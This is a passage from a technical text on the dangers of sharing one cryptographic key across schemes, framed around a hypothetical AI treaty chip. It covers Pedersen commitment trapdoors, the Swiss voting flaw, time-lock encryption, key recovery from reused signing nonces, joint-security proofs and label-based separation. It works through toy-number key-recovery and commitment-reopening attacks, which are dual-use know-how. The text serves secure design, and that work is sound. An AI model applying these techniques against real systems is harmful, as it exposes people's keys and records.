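The harm from an attacker knowing a commitment's salt depends on how easily the committed value can be guessed. Nobody can list the possible weights of an unpublished model, but an attacker could check whether the committed weights match a model it already has. If the committed value is the number of chips in a building, a few thousand guesses may be enough. A similar problem arises when salts are derived from a counter that returns to zero after a reset, because the salts then repeat and opening one commitment reveals the salt of another.

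### A signing key as a trapdoor

Pedersen (1992), in *Non-Interactive and Information-Theoretic Secure Verifiable Secret Sharing*, introduced the commitment $C = g^m h^r$ on the condition that nobody knows the exponent $x$ for which $h = g^x$. Using a device's public signing key as $h$ violates this condition, because the signer knows $x$, the scheme's trapdoor, and can reopen $C$ to any $m'$ with $r' = r + (m - m')/x \bmod q$. A designer might make this mistake because the key is already on file, belongs to the right group and looks like any other element.

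For a small example, take the powers of 2 modulo 23 again, with $q = 11$. Let $g = 2$ and $x = 3$, so $h = 8$. The signer commits to $m = 4$ with $r = 5$:

$$C = 2^4 \cdot 8^5 = 16 \cdot 16 = 3 \pmod{23}.$$

The signer later decides to open the commitment to 7 instead. It computes $r' = 5 + (4 - 7)/3 = 4$ and publishes (7, 4). The verifier checks that $2^7 \cdot 8^4 = 13 \cdot 2 = 3$ modulo 23 and accepts. Nothing in $C$ or the new opening shows that the signer originally committed to a different value.

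The attacker needs both $x$ and one valid opening. Whoever made the commitment already has an opening, but anyone else must wait until one is revealed. If $h$ were the inspectorate's public key instead, the state could not open its own commitments to different values. But after the state had opened one honestly, the inspectorate could show a third party a false opening and claim that the state had committed to something else.

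Cryptographers sometimes want a commitment scheme to have a trapdoor. *On Constant-Round Concurrent Zero-Knowledge from a Knowledge Assumption* (2012) gives the trapdoor to a simulator, an imaginary party in a security proof. The simulator needs it to open commitments to values it didn't know when it made them.

### Why signatures alone don't give the trapdoor away

Pedersen also proved that two different openings of the same commitment reveal $x$. In the example, anyone who sees both (4, 5) and (7, 4) can compute

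$$x = \frac{m - m'}{r' - r} = \frac{4 - 7}{4 - 5} = 3.$$

A signer that cheats in front of two people who compare notes has therefore given them its signing key.

An outsider can't break binding just by collecting Schnorr signatures. If an attacker could obtain signatures on messages of its choice and then open some $C$ in two ways, it could use the same formula to compute $x$ from the two openings and sign any message, which would break the signature scheme. Schnorr signatures are provably unforgeable if discrete logarithms are hard to compute and the hash function behaves like a random one, as Wuille, Nick and Ruffing (2020) note in *Schnorr Signatures for secp256k1*, the specification that Bitcoin uses. The commitment scheme gives the attacker no further help, because making and checking commitments takes only public values. Even the TPM's Diffie-Hellman oracle would not have been enough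 by itself, since the attacker would still have had to find $x$.

The danger therefore comes from whoever holds the key. The designer's mistake was to give the trapdoor to the signer, which also makes the commitment. A signer that reopens its own commitment has not, strictly speaking, carried out a cross-protocol attack, because it already knew $x$ and didn't need to run the signing protocol.

In a treaty chip, the prover would not know the device key, so it could not open the chip's commitments to different values. But if it extracted the key, it could do so for every commitment it had not yet opened for the verifier, including those made before the extraction. With an independent $h$, extracting the key would let the prover forge new signatures but would leave the old commitments binding.

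### Choosing a generator that nobody has a trapdoor for

A trapdoor can arise by accident, as it did in an electronic voting system that Swiss Post proposed and Scytl developed. The system passed encrypted votes through several servers that shuffled them. Each server had to prove that it had not replaced any votes, using a version of Pedersen's commitment with many generators $G_1, G_2, \dots$ in place of $g$. Haines, Lewis and colleagues, in *How not to prove your election outcome*, found that the code made each generator by raising a known element to a random exponent. The exponent is the trapdoor. A malicious server that kept its exponents could alter votes and still produce a proof that passed verification.

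Haines and colleagues demonstrated this with false proofs that the published code accepted. One version of the attack required the server to know the random values used to encrypt the votes it replaced. Another instead relied on someone having set up the election's parameters in a particular way. The researchers saw no sign that anybody had introduced the flaw deliberately. Because of this and other flaws they found, Switzerland did not use the system in its May 2019 referendum or its October 2019 federal elections.

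The trapdoor in this case was not a signing key, so the case shows the damage a trapdoor can do, but not how often designers share keys. It also shows that choosing the generators at random is not enough, since the Swiss generators were random. *Speranza* (2023), a design for privacy-preserving software signing, remarks that $g$ and $h$ "can be chosen randomly". The remark is true but omits the requirement that nobody learn the exponent relating them in the process.

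One way to ensure this is to hash a public label, such as the name of the election, and raise the result to the power $(p-1)/q$, where $p$ is the modulus, which moves the hash into the right group. In the small example, $(23 - 1)/11 = 2$, so a hash of 10 gives $h = 10^2 = 8$ modulo 23. This is the same $h$ as before, but computing it this way doesn't require knowing the number 3. With such small numbers anyone can find the 3 by trial, but this is infeasible in a real group. Anyone can repeat the calculation to check where $h$ came from.

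A public signing key can't pass such a check, because its owner has to choose $x$ first. So the same value can't safely be both a signer's public key and the $h$ in that signer's commitments. Haines and colleagues found the Swiss mistake in other voting software too, including the elliptic-curve part of the UniCrypt library. The systems built on UniCrypt apparently used a safe part of it, but in most cases changing about three lines would have switched them to the unsafe part.

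### A signature that opens a time-locked commitment

The owner of an ordinary commitment can refuse to open it. A time-locked commitment avoids this because the owner encrypts the secret so that anyone can decrypt it after a set date. *tlock* (Gailly, Melissaris and Romailler, 2023) builds such a scheme on a close relationship between signing and decryption.

Their scheme uses identity-based encryption, a method by Boneh and Franklin in which any string can serve as a public key. An authority with a master secret $z$ issues the decryption key for each string. It maps the string $M$ to a point $H(M)$ on an elliptic curve and multiplies this point by $z$. A BLS signature, named after Boneh, Lynn and Shacham, is the result of the same calculation:

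$$\text{signature on } M = z\,H(M) = \text{decryption key for } M.$$

RSA has a similar property, which let DROWN attackers use a decryption oracle to forge signatures. But here, a single signature is enough to decrypt every message anyone has encrypted to $M$.

Decryption relies on a pairing, a function $\hat{e}$ that takes two curve points and satisfies $\hat{e}(aG_1, bG_2) = \hat{e}(G_1, G_2)^{ab}$. The authority's public key is $P = zG_1$. The sender picks a number $u$, publishes $U = uG_1$ and masks the secret with a hash of $\hat{e}(P, H(M))^u$. Whoever has the signature can remove the mask, because

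$$\hat{e}(U,\, z H(M)) = \hat{e}(G_1, H(M))^{uz} = \hat{e}(P, H(M))^u.$$

Suppose the group has order 11, $z = 3$, $u = 2$ and $H(M) = 5G_2$. The sender's exponent is $3 \times 5 \times 2 = 30$, or 8 modulo 11. The signature is $15G_2 = 4G_2$, and its holder also gets $2 \times 4 = 8$. In a real group, nobody can read these multipliers off the points.

In tlock, $u$ is a hash of the secret and a random value, so after decrypting, the recipient can recompute $u$ and check it against $U$. This prevents a ciphertext from opening to two different secrets, even if somebody steals the master key. A dishonest sender can still publish a malformed ciphertext that opens to nothing, which others discover only on the day it can be decrypted. But hiding depends entirely on nobody getting the signature on $M$ early.

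In Pedersen's scheme, by contrast, $C$ contains no information about $m$, so even unlimited computing power can't break hiding, but anyone who knows $x$ can break binding. Gailly and colleagues warn that a quantum computer would expose everything encrypted with their scheme. That would matter for commitments a state wants to keep hidden for decades.

To open a time-locked commitment early, an attacker needs one signature on the exact string $M$. If the key's holder signs any string that people submit, as a notary might, the attacker can get this signature by submitting $M$, without forging a signature or breaking the encryption. Signatures on other strings don't help the attacker, because the definition of security that Gailly and colleagues use already gives the attacker the decryption keys for all other rounds. Conversely, an authority that issues the decryption key for a string has thereby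 signed that string.

### How a deployed time lock restricts its key

tlock runs on the League of Entropy, a network of companies, universities and other organisations that publishes random numbers. At the time of the paper, its members jointly signed the number of the current round every 30 seconds. To lock a secret until a certain date, the sender encrypts it to the number of the round that will fall on that date. drand (2023), the project behind the network's software, announced support for this on its main network in March 2023, when 18 organisations operated more than 21 nodes. Gailly and colleagues counted 23 nodes, of which 13 had to cooperate to make a signature. The members had generated the key jointly, so no single machine had ever held it.

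Two restrictions keep the secrets locked. First, an attacker would have to control 13 nodes to get a signature early. Second, in normal operation the nodes use the key to sign only the current round number, so outsiders cannot submit their own strings. The threshold alone would not be enough, because if honest nodes signed strings on request, anyone could have them sign a future round number.

The network originally included the previous signature in each message it signed, so nobody could know in advance what it would sign. A newer version signs only the round number. Because these messages are predictable, Gailly and colleagues could add time-locked encryption without changing the network further, and its operators don't need to know that anyone is using it. Outsiders can therefore give a BLS key a second use without its owner's consent, by encrypting to a string that the owner will one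 day sign. An inspectorate that time-locks a list of planned inspections would have to know about every other use of the key, or someone might open the list early.

Gailly and colleagues also describe an extension in which a network signs a string once the conditions written in it are true, for example that a certain round has passed and a fund holds a certain amount. Using the time lock's key for this would be risky. If someone could submit an already true condition whose encoding matched a future round number, the network's signature would unlock everything encrypted to that round. This attack is hypothetical, but it shows that much of the time lock's safety comes from limiting what the key signs.

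### A salt that is also a signing nonce

The most damaging combination is possible even with a plain hash commitment. In a hypothetical example, a device commits to a digest $m$ and also signs $m$ with a Schnorr signature. It needs a salt $r$ for the commitment and a nonce $w$ for the signature. Both should be unpredictable, so the programmer uses the same function for both, $r = w = F(k, m)$, where $k$ is a secret inside the device. Nothing in the input to $F$ indicates whether the output will be used as a salt or a nonce.

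The signature consists of $R = g^w$ and

$$s = w + ex \bmod q,$$

where $x$ is the signing key and $e$ is a hash of $R$, the public key and $m$. When the device opens its commitment, it publishes $m$, from which anyone can compute $e$, and $r$, which equals $w$. The signing key follows at once:

$$x = \frac{s - r}{e} \bmod q.$$

In the group of order 11, let $r = 5$, $e = 4$ and $s = 6$. Then $x = (6 - 5)/4 = 1/4$, which is 3 modulo 11 because $4 \times 3 = 12 \equiv 1$. An observer can spot the mistake by checking that $R$ equals $g^r = 2^5 = 9$ modulo 23.

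The attacker needs one signature and one opening, which the device may well publish in normal operation. The attack works even if $k$ and $x$ are unrelated secrets, because the leak comes from the repeated value. An engineer who checked only that each key had one purpose could therefore miss the problem. Conversely, someone who has stolen $x$ can take the signature on a plausible guess for $m$ and compute the salt as $r = s - ex$. If the result opens the commitment, the guess was right.

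### Documented failures with repeated signing nonces

Real signing keys have leaked in closely related ways. If a device uses the same signing nonce for two different messages, subtracting one signature from the other removes it:

$$x = \frac{s_1 - s_2}{e_1 - e_2} \bmod q.$$

The same problem affects ECDSA, another widely used signature scheme. *Sleep Reveals the Nonce* (2026) cites the recovery of Sony's PlayStation 3 signing key, which was possible because the signing nonces were predictable. *Chain Reactions* (2026) reports repeated signing nonces among automated traders on the Polygon blockchain, some of them shared between different wallets, so even separate keys can be at risk. One signing nonce shared by two keys gives two equations with three unknowns, but a second signing nonce shared by the same keys brings the total to four equations with four unknowns, which an observer can usually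 solve.

A common remedy is RFC 6979, a standard that computes the signing nonce from the private key and the message, so that a bad random number generator can't do any harm. But this makes signing nonces repeatable, and two schemes that apply the same function to the same inputs will get the same one. Wuille and colleagues warn that if a device uses one key for both ECDSA and Schnorr signatures, and derives the signing nonces for both with RFC 6979, the signatures can leak the key. For a single message, the two signatures are

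$$s = w + ex, \qquad s' = \frac{d + tx}{w},$$

where $d$ is the digest that ECDSA signs and $t$ is a public number computed from $g^w$. These are two equations with only $w$ and $x$ unknown, so an observer can calculate

$$x = \frac{s s' - d}{t + e s'} \bmod q.$$

Each scheme is secure by itself, and the device follows both specifications correctly, so this is a cross-protocol attack in the full sense. Of the cases with two signatures, it is the closest in principle to the constructed example. To prevent it, Wuille and colleagues put a label into the function that derives their signing nonces. Gmaxwell adds in *derandomized nonce notes* that an unlabelled function can cause problems across protocols, potentially even on different elliptic curves.

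Zellic's security audit finding *Nonce reuse in adaptor signatures allows recovering signing key* describes a similar fault in the deployed software of Babylon, a blockchain whose committee members produced adaptor signatures. An adaptor signature is a signature locked under somebody else's encryption key, so it somewhat resembles a commitment. Babylon's code derived the signing nonce from the private key and the message but left out the encryption key. When a committee member locked signatures on the same message under two encryption keys, both could have the same nonce, and anyone who saw them could calculate the member's signing key without unlocking either.

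In Zellic's tests, one such pair revealed the key about a third of the time. The other attempts failed because a separate bug made the signing nonces differ. With ten pairs, the auditors recovered almost every key. They also recovered a committee member's key from data returned by an ordinary query. Babylon's developers have since fixed the fault.

Greg Maxwell had proposed a rule that would have prevented the flaw in Babylon's code, where the encryption key affected $e$ but not the signing nonce. He argued that the function deriving the nonce should take in everything that affects $e$, except $R$ itself. Perrin (2020) quotes and endorses his argument in *Ed25519 / EdDSA key leakage due to fragility in recommended nonce procedure*. The rule alone would not prevent the constructed example, because it concerns signatures and the programmer in that example has used the same function for a salt.

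These cases make the constructed example plausible, but none of them involves opening a commitment. The example requires several mistakes at once: a deterministic function, the same secret and message, and no label for either purpose. However, it needs only one signature, while the documented leaks from repeated signing nonces need at least two. A programmer may take less care with a salt than with a signing nonce, because the device is supposed to publish the salt eventually.

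| Scheme | Shared secret | Access the attacker needs | Property lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salted hash, $H(m \,\| \,r)$ | Function and secret that produce the salt | A command that returns the same output, and a list of plausible secrets | Hiding |
| Pedersen commitment, $g^m h^r$ | Signing key $x$, if $h = g^x$ | $x$ itself and one valid opening | Binding |
| Time-locked commitment | BLS signing key | One early signature on the string that names the opening date | Hiding |
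| Any commitment whose salt is also a signing nonce | The value $r = w$ | The opening and one Schnorr signature made with $w$ | Secrecy of the signing key |

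## When sharing a key is provably safe

Key separation is a rule of thumb, and many pairs of schemes can share a key without harm. In *Securely Combining Public-Key Cryptosystems* (2001), Haber and Pinkas set out to test the rule, a piece of "engineering folklore", mathematically. They also had a practical reason, since a large system that uses its public keys only for signatures may later need encryption. Giving every user a second key means new certificates, longer revocation lists and software changes throughout the system. Most of this work would be unnecessary if users could safely decrypt with their existing keys.

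### Joint security

As before, let $P$ and $Q$ be schemes that share a secret $S$. Haber and Pinkas give the attacker on $P$ an oracle for $Q$ and require that this gain it nothing. For every efficient attacker $A$ that uses both schemes, there must be an efficient attacker $A'$ that uses only $P$ and does almost as well:

$$\Pr[A^{P(S),\,Q(S)} \text{ breaks } P] \le \Pr[A'^{P(S)} \text{ breaks } P] + \text{a negligible amount}.$$

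If $P$ is secure by itself, this condition rules out every cross-protocol attack on $P$ that works through $Q$. The two schemes are jointly secure if each is secure alone and the condition also holds with their roles reversed. For a signature scheme and an encryption scheme, joint security is defined by two games. In the first, the attacker can have any ciphertext decrypted and must forge a signature. In the second, the attacker chooses two messages, receives an encryption of one and must guess which it is. It can have any message signed and any other ciphertext decrypted.

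Two schemes that are each secure alone can be insecure together. *On the Joint Security of Encryption and Signature, Revisited* (Paterson, Schuldt and colleagues, 2011) shows this with a contrived example. The signature scheme attaches the private decryption key to every signature, which is harmless as long as nobody encrypts anything with the matching public key. The encryption scheme returns the private signing key whenever it receives a malformed ciphertext. When the two are used together, an attacker can learn both private keys from one signature and one malformed ciphertext.

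### Signing without the private key

To prove that $Q$ doesn't help against $P$, a cryptographer builds a simulator, a program that answers the attacker's requests to $Q$ without knowing $S$. If the attacker can't tell the simulator's answers from real ones, the attacker could have produced equally useful answers itself. With independent keys, the simulator can use a key of its own. With a shared key, it would have to sign without the private key, which seems to require forgery.

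The usual solution is the random-oracle model, in which nobody can compute the hash function $H$ alone. Everyone sends inputs to an oracle, which returns a random value for each new input and the same value if that input is repeated. In the proof, the simulator plays the oracle, so it can choose the hash values as long as they look random.

As before, a Schnorr signature under the public key $y = g^x$ consists of $R = g^w$ and $s = w + ex \bmod q$, with $e = H(R \,\|\, y \,\|\, m)$. The verifier checks that $g^s = R\,y^e$. The simulator works backwards:

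1. It picks $s$ and $e$ at random.
2. It computes $R = g^s y^{-e}$.
3. It sets $H(R \,\|\, y \,\|\, m) = e$ and returns $R$ and $s$.

The powers of 2 modulo 23 again serve as an example, with $q = 11$, $g = 2$ and $y = 8$. The simulator picks $s = 9$ and $e = 4$. It computes $2^9 = 6$ and $8^4 = 2$, so $R = 6/2 = 3$, and sets the hash value to 4. The verifier checks that $2^9 = 6$ equals $3 \cdot 2 = 6$, and accepts. The simulator never used the private key, which is 3. A real signer who chose $w = 8$ would have got the same signature, because $2^8 = 3$ and $8 + 4 \cdot 3 = 20$, which is 9 modulo 11. In general, real and simulated signatures are both uniformly distributed over the valid values, so the attacker can't distinguish them.

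A forger can't use this trick in the real world, where $H$ is a fixed public function and $e$ depends on $R$. In the proof, Step 3 can fail only if the attacker has already requested the hash of that exact string. With a group of about $2^{256}$ elements and $2^{80}$ earlier requests, this happens with probability about $2^{-176}$ per signature.

Haber and Pinkas give a simulator of this kind for El Gamal signatures and leave the Schnorr version to a longer paper because the proof is very similar. They treat RSA-PSS, a modern way of formatting RSA signatures, similarly. With the small key used earlier, $N = 55$ and $e = 3$, their simulator would choose the signature first, say 2, cube it to get 8, and set the hash values so that 8 is the correctly formatted version of the message.

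### Where the simulator fails

Suppose a device uses one key and one hash function for two Schnorr-type schemes, one for quotes and one for diagnostic reports, and both hash $R \,\|\, y \,\|\, m$ in the same format. A proof that the diagnostic scheme doesn't endanger quotes needs a simulator that can answer requests for diagnostic signatures. The simulator answers a request for $m$ by setting $H(R \,\|\, y \,\|\, m) = e$, but this also makes $R$ and $s$ a valid quote signature on $m$. The attacker can return it as a forged quote and win. The proof would normally use a winning attacker to find $x$, but it can't here because the simulator made the winning signature itself. This failure corresponds to a real attack, since the prover could present a real diagnostic signature as a quote.

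Partial overlap between the two schemes' hash inputs can also break a proof. A simulator that has set a string's hash to one value for one scheme can't also give it a different value that the other scheme requires. If the schemes' hash inputs can never coincide, setting a value for one doesn't affect the other.

The order of events matters too. In the interactive form of Schnorr's scheme, used for proving identity, the device sends $R$, the verifier replies with a random $e$, and the device returns $s$. Cryptographers consider this form secure by itself, and a treaty designer might use it as a quick check that a chip is present. In this constructed example, the chip also signs quotes with the same key. The prover takes the verifier's role in an identity check, receives $R$, writes a false quote $m$, and sends $e = H(R \,\|\, y \,\|\, m)$ in place of a random number. The chip's answer completes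 a valid signature on $m$. A simulator can't imitate the identity check either, because it needs to choose $e$ before $R$, but the check makes it send $R$ before it receives $e$. Adding a label to the quote format would not help, because the prover writes $m$ and can include the label.

### Decrypting without the private key

For joint security in the other direction, the simulator has to decrypt. One method uses an encryption scheme with two ways to decrypt. In the Cramer-Shoup scheme, the public key includes $g_1$, $g_2$ and $h = g_1^z$. The sender picks a random $r$, sends $u_1 = g_1^r$ and $u_2 = g_2^r$, and hides the message by multiplying it by $h^r$. The key's owner recovers $h^r$ by computing $u_1^z$. If $z$ is also a Schnorr signing key, the simulator doesn't have it, but it can still choose $g_2$. It picks a number $t$ and sets $g_2 = h^{1/t}$, so it can recover $h^r$ by computing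 $u_2^t$.

Modulo 23, with $g_1 = 2$, $z = 3$ and $h = 8$, the simulator might pick $t = 5$, which gives $g_2 = 9$. If the sender picks $r = 2$, then $u_1 = 4$, $u_2 = 12$ and the mask is $8^2 = 18$. The owner computes the mask as $4^3 = 18$, and the simulator computes it as $12^5 = 18$. The scheme also checks that $u_1$ and $u_2$ come from the same $r$, using other parts of the key that the simulator knows. This proof doesn't need a random oracle.

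The other method suits RSA encryption with OAEP+, a padding format that mixes the message with hash values. An attacker is very unlikely to produce a valid OAEP+ ciphertext without submitting the message to the hash function. The simulator looks through the attacker's hash requests, re-encrypts each candidate message and returns the one whose encryption matches the ciphertext, or rejects the ciphertext if none does. Cryptographers call such schemes plaintext-aware, because a decryption oracle gives attackers only what they already know. The old padding in SSL and TLS, which made DROWN possible, lacked this property.

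Haber and Pinkas proved that RSA-PSS signatures and OAEP+ encryption can safely share a key. Patton and Shrimpton credit them with the result for OAEP, but Haber and Pinkas only planned to discuss standard RSA-OAEP in a longer version. They did not find a general test for which pairs of schemes can safely share a key.

### Sharing the whole key without a random oracle

Without a random oracle, a simulator that signs under an unchanged public key would be a forger. Paterson and colleagues point out that Haber and Pinkas therefore had to keep part of the public key specific to each scheme. Their own constructions allow encryption and signatures to share an entire key pair.

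The simpler of these constructions uses identity-based encryption, the method behind tlock, in which the decryption key for a string also serves as a signature on it. This is why an early signature would open a time-locked commitment. To sign $m$, the owner issues the decryption key for $0 \,\|\, m$. To encrypt, the sender generates a one-time signing key, encrypts to 1 followed by the matching public key, and signs the ciphertext. Because the strings used for signing and encryption always differ in their first bit, no signature can open a ciphertext.

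The second construction is more efficient. At a standard security level, its public key takes 1,280 bits, while the best comparable design with separate keys takes 1,792. Signatures and ciphertexts are equally long in both. The shared key saves 64 bytes per device, or 64 megabytes for a million chips. It saves nothing on private keys, because a device can store one random seed and regenerate both keys from it. It may not save certificates either, since an inspectorate could certify both public keys in one document. Paterson and colleagues argue, plausibly, that such savings may be critical for cheap smart cards, but the savings would hardly matter for an AI chip that costs $30,000.

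In 2014, Bellare, Meiklejohn and Thomson introduced key-versatile signatures, which let the owner of an existing key start signing with it without changing the key or weakening its original use. The method requires public parameters with a trapdoor, which the simulator in the proof uses to sign without the private key. Whoever generates the parameters must not keep the trapdoor, or they could forge everyone's signatures, so rival states would presumably have to generate them together.

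All these results combine schemes of different kinds. In 2010, Tolga Acar and others studied the similar problem of using one key in several schemes of the same kind, such as two signature schemes, under the name cryptographic agility. The leak when ECDSA and Schnorr signatures use the same key and derive the same signing nonce is a failure of agility.

### One payment standard, two results

EMV, the global standard for credit and debit card transactions, allows a card to use one RSA key pair for both encryption and signatures, to save storage and certification costs. Patton and Shrimpton report that Degabriele and colleagues found an attack in 2012 that uses the card's decryption operation to forge signatures. Degabriele's group also proved that Schnorr signatures and a form of hybrid encryption remain secure when they share a key pair. Elliptic-curve algorithms of these kinds were then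 under consideration for a later version of the standard.

In RSA, decryption and signing differ only in their padding, so weak padding lets an attacker use one to perform the other. In hybrid encryption, the sender picks a random $u$, sends $U = g^u$ and encrypts the message under a symmetric key obtained by hashing $y^u$. The card computes $U^x$, which equals $y^u$, and hashes it to get the same key. It releases the message only if an integrity check succeeds, and it never reveals $U^x$.

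Whether a card can safely share a key between algorithms depends on which algorithms they are, and changing them can make an unsafe combination safe. This is the best argument against treating key separation as an absolute rule. However, the proof for the elliptic-curve algorithms assumes that the card exposes only complete signing and decryption operations, not intermediate values, so it would no longer apply if a diagnostic command returned $U^x$.

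### Attackers who can reach the whole interface

Patton and Shrimpton object to joint security because a proof about two schemes covers only an attacker who can call those two schemes, while attackers on real devices can often call everything in the device's programming interface. Some commands expose a smaller step than any complete scheme would, as the TPM's Diffie-Hellman oracle did. Similarly, one command on the YubiHSM, a device for protecting keys, applied a raw cipher under a key that also encrypted longer messages. Künnemann and others showed that an attacker could use the command to recover those messages. A complete protocol that nobody had considered can also cause harm, as in a chosen protocol attack.

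Keyless SSL puts a sound signature scheme behind a risky interface. It lets Cloudflare, which relays web traffic, accept encrypted connections for a customer without holding the customer's private key. The customer's server signs what Cloudflare sends, but it receives only a digest, so it can't tell which protocol the signature is for. Bhargavan and others found that the interface could be used against QUIC. If the server had not restricted requests to authenticated partners, anyone could have used it to impersonate a QUIC server.

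Shrimpton, Stam and Warinschi (2016), in *A Modular Treatment of Cryptographic APIs*, had already modelled the interfaces of smart cards and other key-protecting hardware. They showed how to build a secure interface from a secure key-management part and secure implementations of functions such as encryption. Patton and Shrimpton assume a stronger attacker, who can call the very interface that the target application uses. They define an exposed interface attack as a game:

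1. The referee generates a key pair and gives the attacker the public key.
2. The attacker chooses a context, which is a string naming the target application, and starts that application's ordinary security game.
3. It plays this game while also calling any operation of the interface directly, with any input and any context except the target's.
4. It wins if it achieves the goal of the ordinary game, such as forging a signature.

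The direct calls represent all other applications that might use the key, including badly designed or malicious ones, so an analyst doesn't have to list them in advance, as a joint security proof would require. In return, each operation's output must depend on the context, so that an output obtained under one context is useless under another. Patton and Shrimpton call this property context separability.

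The real device must enforce the exception in step 3. If the prover could call a chip's general signing command with the context reserved for quotes, it could sign false quotes and the proof would not apply. The chip would have to use that context only for quotes it composes itself, much as a TPM prevents restricted keys from signing outside data that begins with its marker.

### A bare Diffie-Hellman command, EdDSA and Noise

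Patton and Shrimpton's proofs also rely on simulators. Their main theorem is that an application that is safe with an old interface remains safe with a new one if a simulator that can call only the old interface can convincingly imitate the new one. A firmware update that adds a seventh protocol to a device with six could in principle be checked this way without reanalyzing all seven.

Patton and Shrimpton applied the theory to three cases. The first is a bare Diffie-Hellman command, which takes any group element $u$ and returns $u^x$. A simulator would have to compute $u^x$ from $u$ and $g^x$ alone, and the security of Diffie-Hellman key exchange depends on this being infeasible. They prove that exposing this command is not safe in general for any interface based on such keys. Some applications would remain secure, as the TPM's oracle showed, but a designer would have to examine each one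 separately. The same exponentiation is acceptable inside hybrid encryption because the card hashes the result and keeps it secret.

The second case is EdDSA, a widely used family of Schnorr-type signatures. For the variants in the standard that accept a context string, Patton and Shrimpton prove in the random-oracle model that an attacker gains nothing from signatures made under other contexts, provided the target application always signs and verifies under its own. They also prove that designers can safely add EdDSA signing, even in the variants without contexts, to other interfaces that use the same type of key, if those interfaces meet certain requirements.

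The third, Noise, is a framework for building protocols that set up encrypted connections. A designer picks a handshake pattern, which specifies the messages the two sides exchange and so determines how secure the connection is. Patton and Shrimpton proved that, with a small change to the rules for processing messages, all the patterns their interface supports can safely share a key if the applications use different contexts. They had to exclude some patterns because no interface that can run them would pass their test. Their paper left open whether sharing keys is safe in unmodified Noise.

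These results cover whole families of protocols at once, but the theory has two limits that matter for a treaty device. First, it covers only interfaces that keep no state between calls. SPDM's mode switch depended on values the responder stored from an earlier message, and a log head depends on every entry before it, so neither fits the model. Second, the theory covers only one user's keys at a time, whereas a prover might attack a million chips at once and need to succeed with only one.

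### Whether a treaty device could rely on such a proof

The disagreement between the two groups is limited. Patton and Shrimpton found no errors in the joint security proofs and borrowed many of their techniques. For a payment card with a fixed list of commands, a proof about those commands may be enough. But when the suspected attacker owns the chip and can program it, their access is much closer to that in an exposed interface attack.

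Haber and Pinkas advise designers to prefer independent keys and to share one only when they have "a proof, rather than just a heuristic argument". Some of their reasons are unrelated to attacks. For example, an organisation may want to destroy an old signing key so that nobody can make new signatures with it, but archive a decryption key so that it can still read old data. The two keys may also need different protection or different revocation rules.

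None of the proofs described here covers attestation, log signing and commitments together. The broadest result is from Paterson and colleagues, who prove that signatures, encryption and signcryption (signing and encrypting in one operation) can all use the same key pair. That result doesn't transfer to the invented treaty chip, because the chip doesn't encrypt anything, its logs depend on stored state, and it derives its commitment salts from the same root secret as its device key. A proof for the chip would have to let the attacker use every command the prover can send, in any order, including resets and the opening of old commitments. It would also have to show that no use of the hash function interferes with another. Such a proof may well be possible for a small, fixed design, but the designers would have to produce it before citing the literature on joint security to defend a shared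 key.

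## Message labels and separate keys as remedies

Few designers will write a joint security proof covering every function of a device. They usually choose a simpler remedy, either domain separation, which keeps a single key and adds a label to everything it signs to identify the function, or key separation, which gives each function its own key.

### Why labels work

Suppose a device uses one signing key for several purposes, each with its own label $\ell$, such as "quote" or "log head". To sign a message $m$ for one of these purposes, it signs the string $\text{Encode}(\ell, m)$ instead of $m$. The encoding must never produce the same string from two different pairs of label and message. A verifier who expects a log head checks the signature against $\text{Encode}(\text{"log head"}, m)$.

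If every signer and every verifier follows this rule, nobody can pass off a signature for one use as a signature for another without breaking the signature scheme itself. The proof is short. Suppose an attacker $A$ can get signatures for all the uses, on messages of its choice, and still produce a signature $s^*$ that passes as a quote on some $m^*$ that the device never signed as a quote. Then another attacker, $B$, can use $A$ to win the forgery game of Goldwasser and colleagues:

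1. Whenever $A$ requests a signature on $m$ for the use $\ell$, $B$ asks the game's signer to sign $\text{Encode}(\ell, m)$ and passes the answer to $A$.
2. When $A$ outputs $m^*$ and $s^*$, $B$ submits $\text{Encode}(\text{"quote"}, m^*)$ with $s^*$.

This counts as a forgery because the signer has never signed that string. Requests for other uses had other labels, so they produced different strings, and requests for quotes concerned other messages. Therefore

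$$\Pr[A \text{ forges a quote}] \le \Pr[B \text{ forges a signature}].$$

$B$ makes exactly as many requests as $A$, so the bound loses nothing. The argument works for any unforgeable signature scheme and needs no random oracle. It also covers uses that designers add later, as long as each gets a new label. (Patton and Shrimpton's context separability extends the idea from signatures to a device's whole interface.)

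However, $B$ can answer only signature requests. If the device also decrypts with the same key, or raises chosen group elements to a secret power, $B$ cannot simulate it and the proof fails. For example, labels would not have prevented the forgery that DROWN made possible against QUIC, because the attacker writes the forged message and could include the correct label before submitting the result for decryption.

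### One log key, two kinds of statement

Certificate Transparency uses public logs to record the certificates browsers trust, so that website owners can notice certificates issued to impostors. Laurie, Langley and Kasper specified it in RFC 6962 in 2013. Each log uses one key to sign two kinds of statement. When someone submits a certificate, the log signs a timestamp as a promise to add the certificate within a fixed period. It also signs a log head at regular intervals. If a promise could pass as a log head, someone might submit a specially constructed certificate and obtain the log's signature on a false history.

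A type byte ensures that no string can be both a promise and a log head. Both statements start with a version byte, then the type byte, which is 0 for a promise and 1 for a log head, and then an eight-byte timestamp. A log head continues with the number of entries in eight bytes and a 32-byte hash, for a total of 50 bytes, while a promise continues with data about the certificate. The two statements also differ in length, but adding a field could remove that difference.

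RFC 6962 applies the same method to its hash function. The log arranges its entries in a tree where each node's hash covers the two hashes below it. The hash of an entry $d$ is $H(00 \,\|\, d)$, and the hash of a node above $a$ and $b$ is $H(01 \,\|\, a \,\|\, b)$. Without the leading bytes, an attacker could present the string $a \,\|\, b$ as an entry, because its hash would equal the node's. An auditor might then accept a proof that the log contained an entry nobody had submitted.

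### Context strings

Several newer standards reserve a place for a label, usually called a context string:

| Standard | What comes before the message |
|---|---|
| TLS 1.3 | 64 spaces, a text naming the protocol version and the signer's role, and a zero byte |
| SPDM 1.2 and later | 100 bytes that name the protocol version and the purpose of the signature |
| Ed25519ctx | A fixed 32-byte text, a flag, the length of the context, and the context |
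| ML-DSA | A flag, the length of the context, and the context |

The 64 spaces before the label in TLS 1.3 keep signatures from TLS 1.2, which used no labels, from passing as TLS 1.3 signatures. In some TLS 1.2 handshakes, the server signs 32 bytes chosen by the client, then 32 random bytes of its own, then its key exchange values. The TLS 1.3 label for servers has 33 characters, so without the spaces a malicious client could have supplied all but the last of them. With the spaces, a TLS 1.2 signature could pass as a TLS 1.3 one only if the server's 32 random bytes were all spaces, which has a probability of $2^{-256}$.

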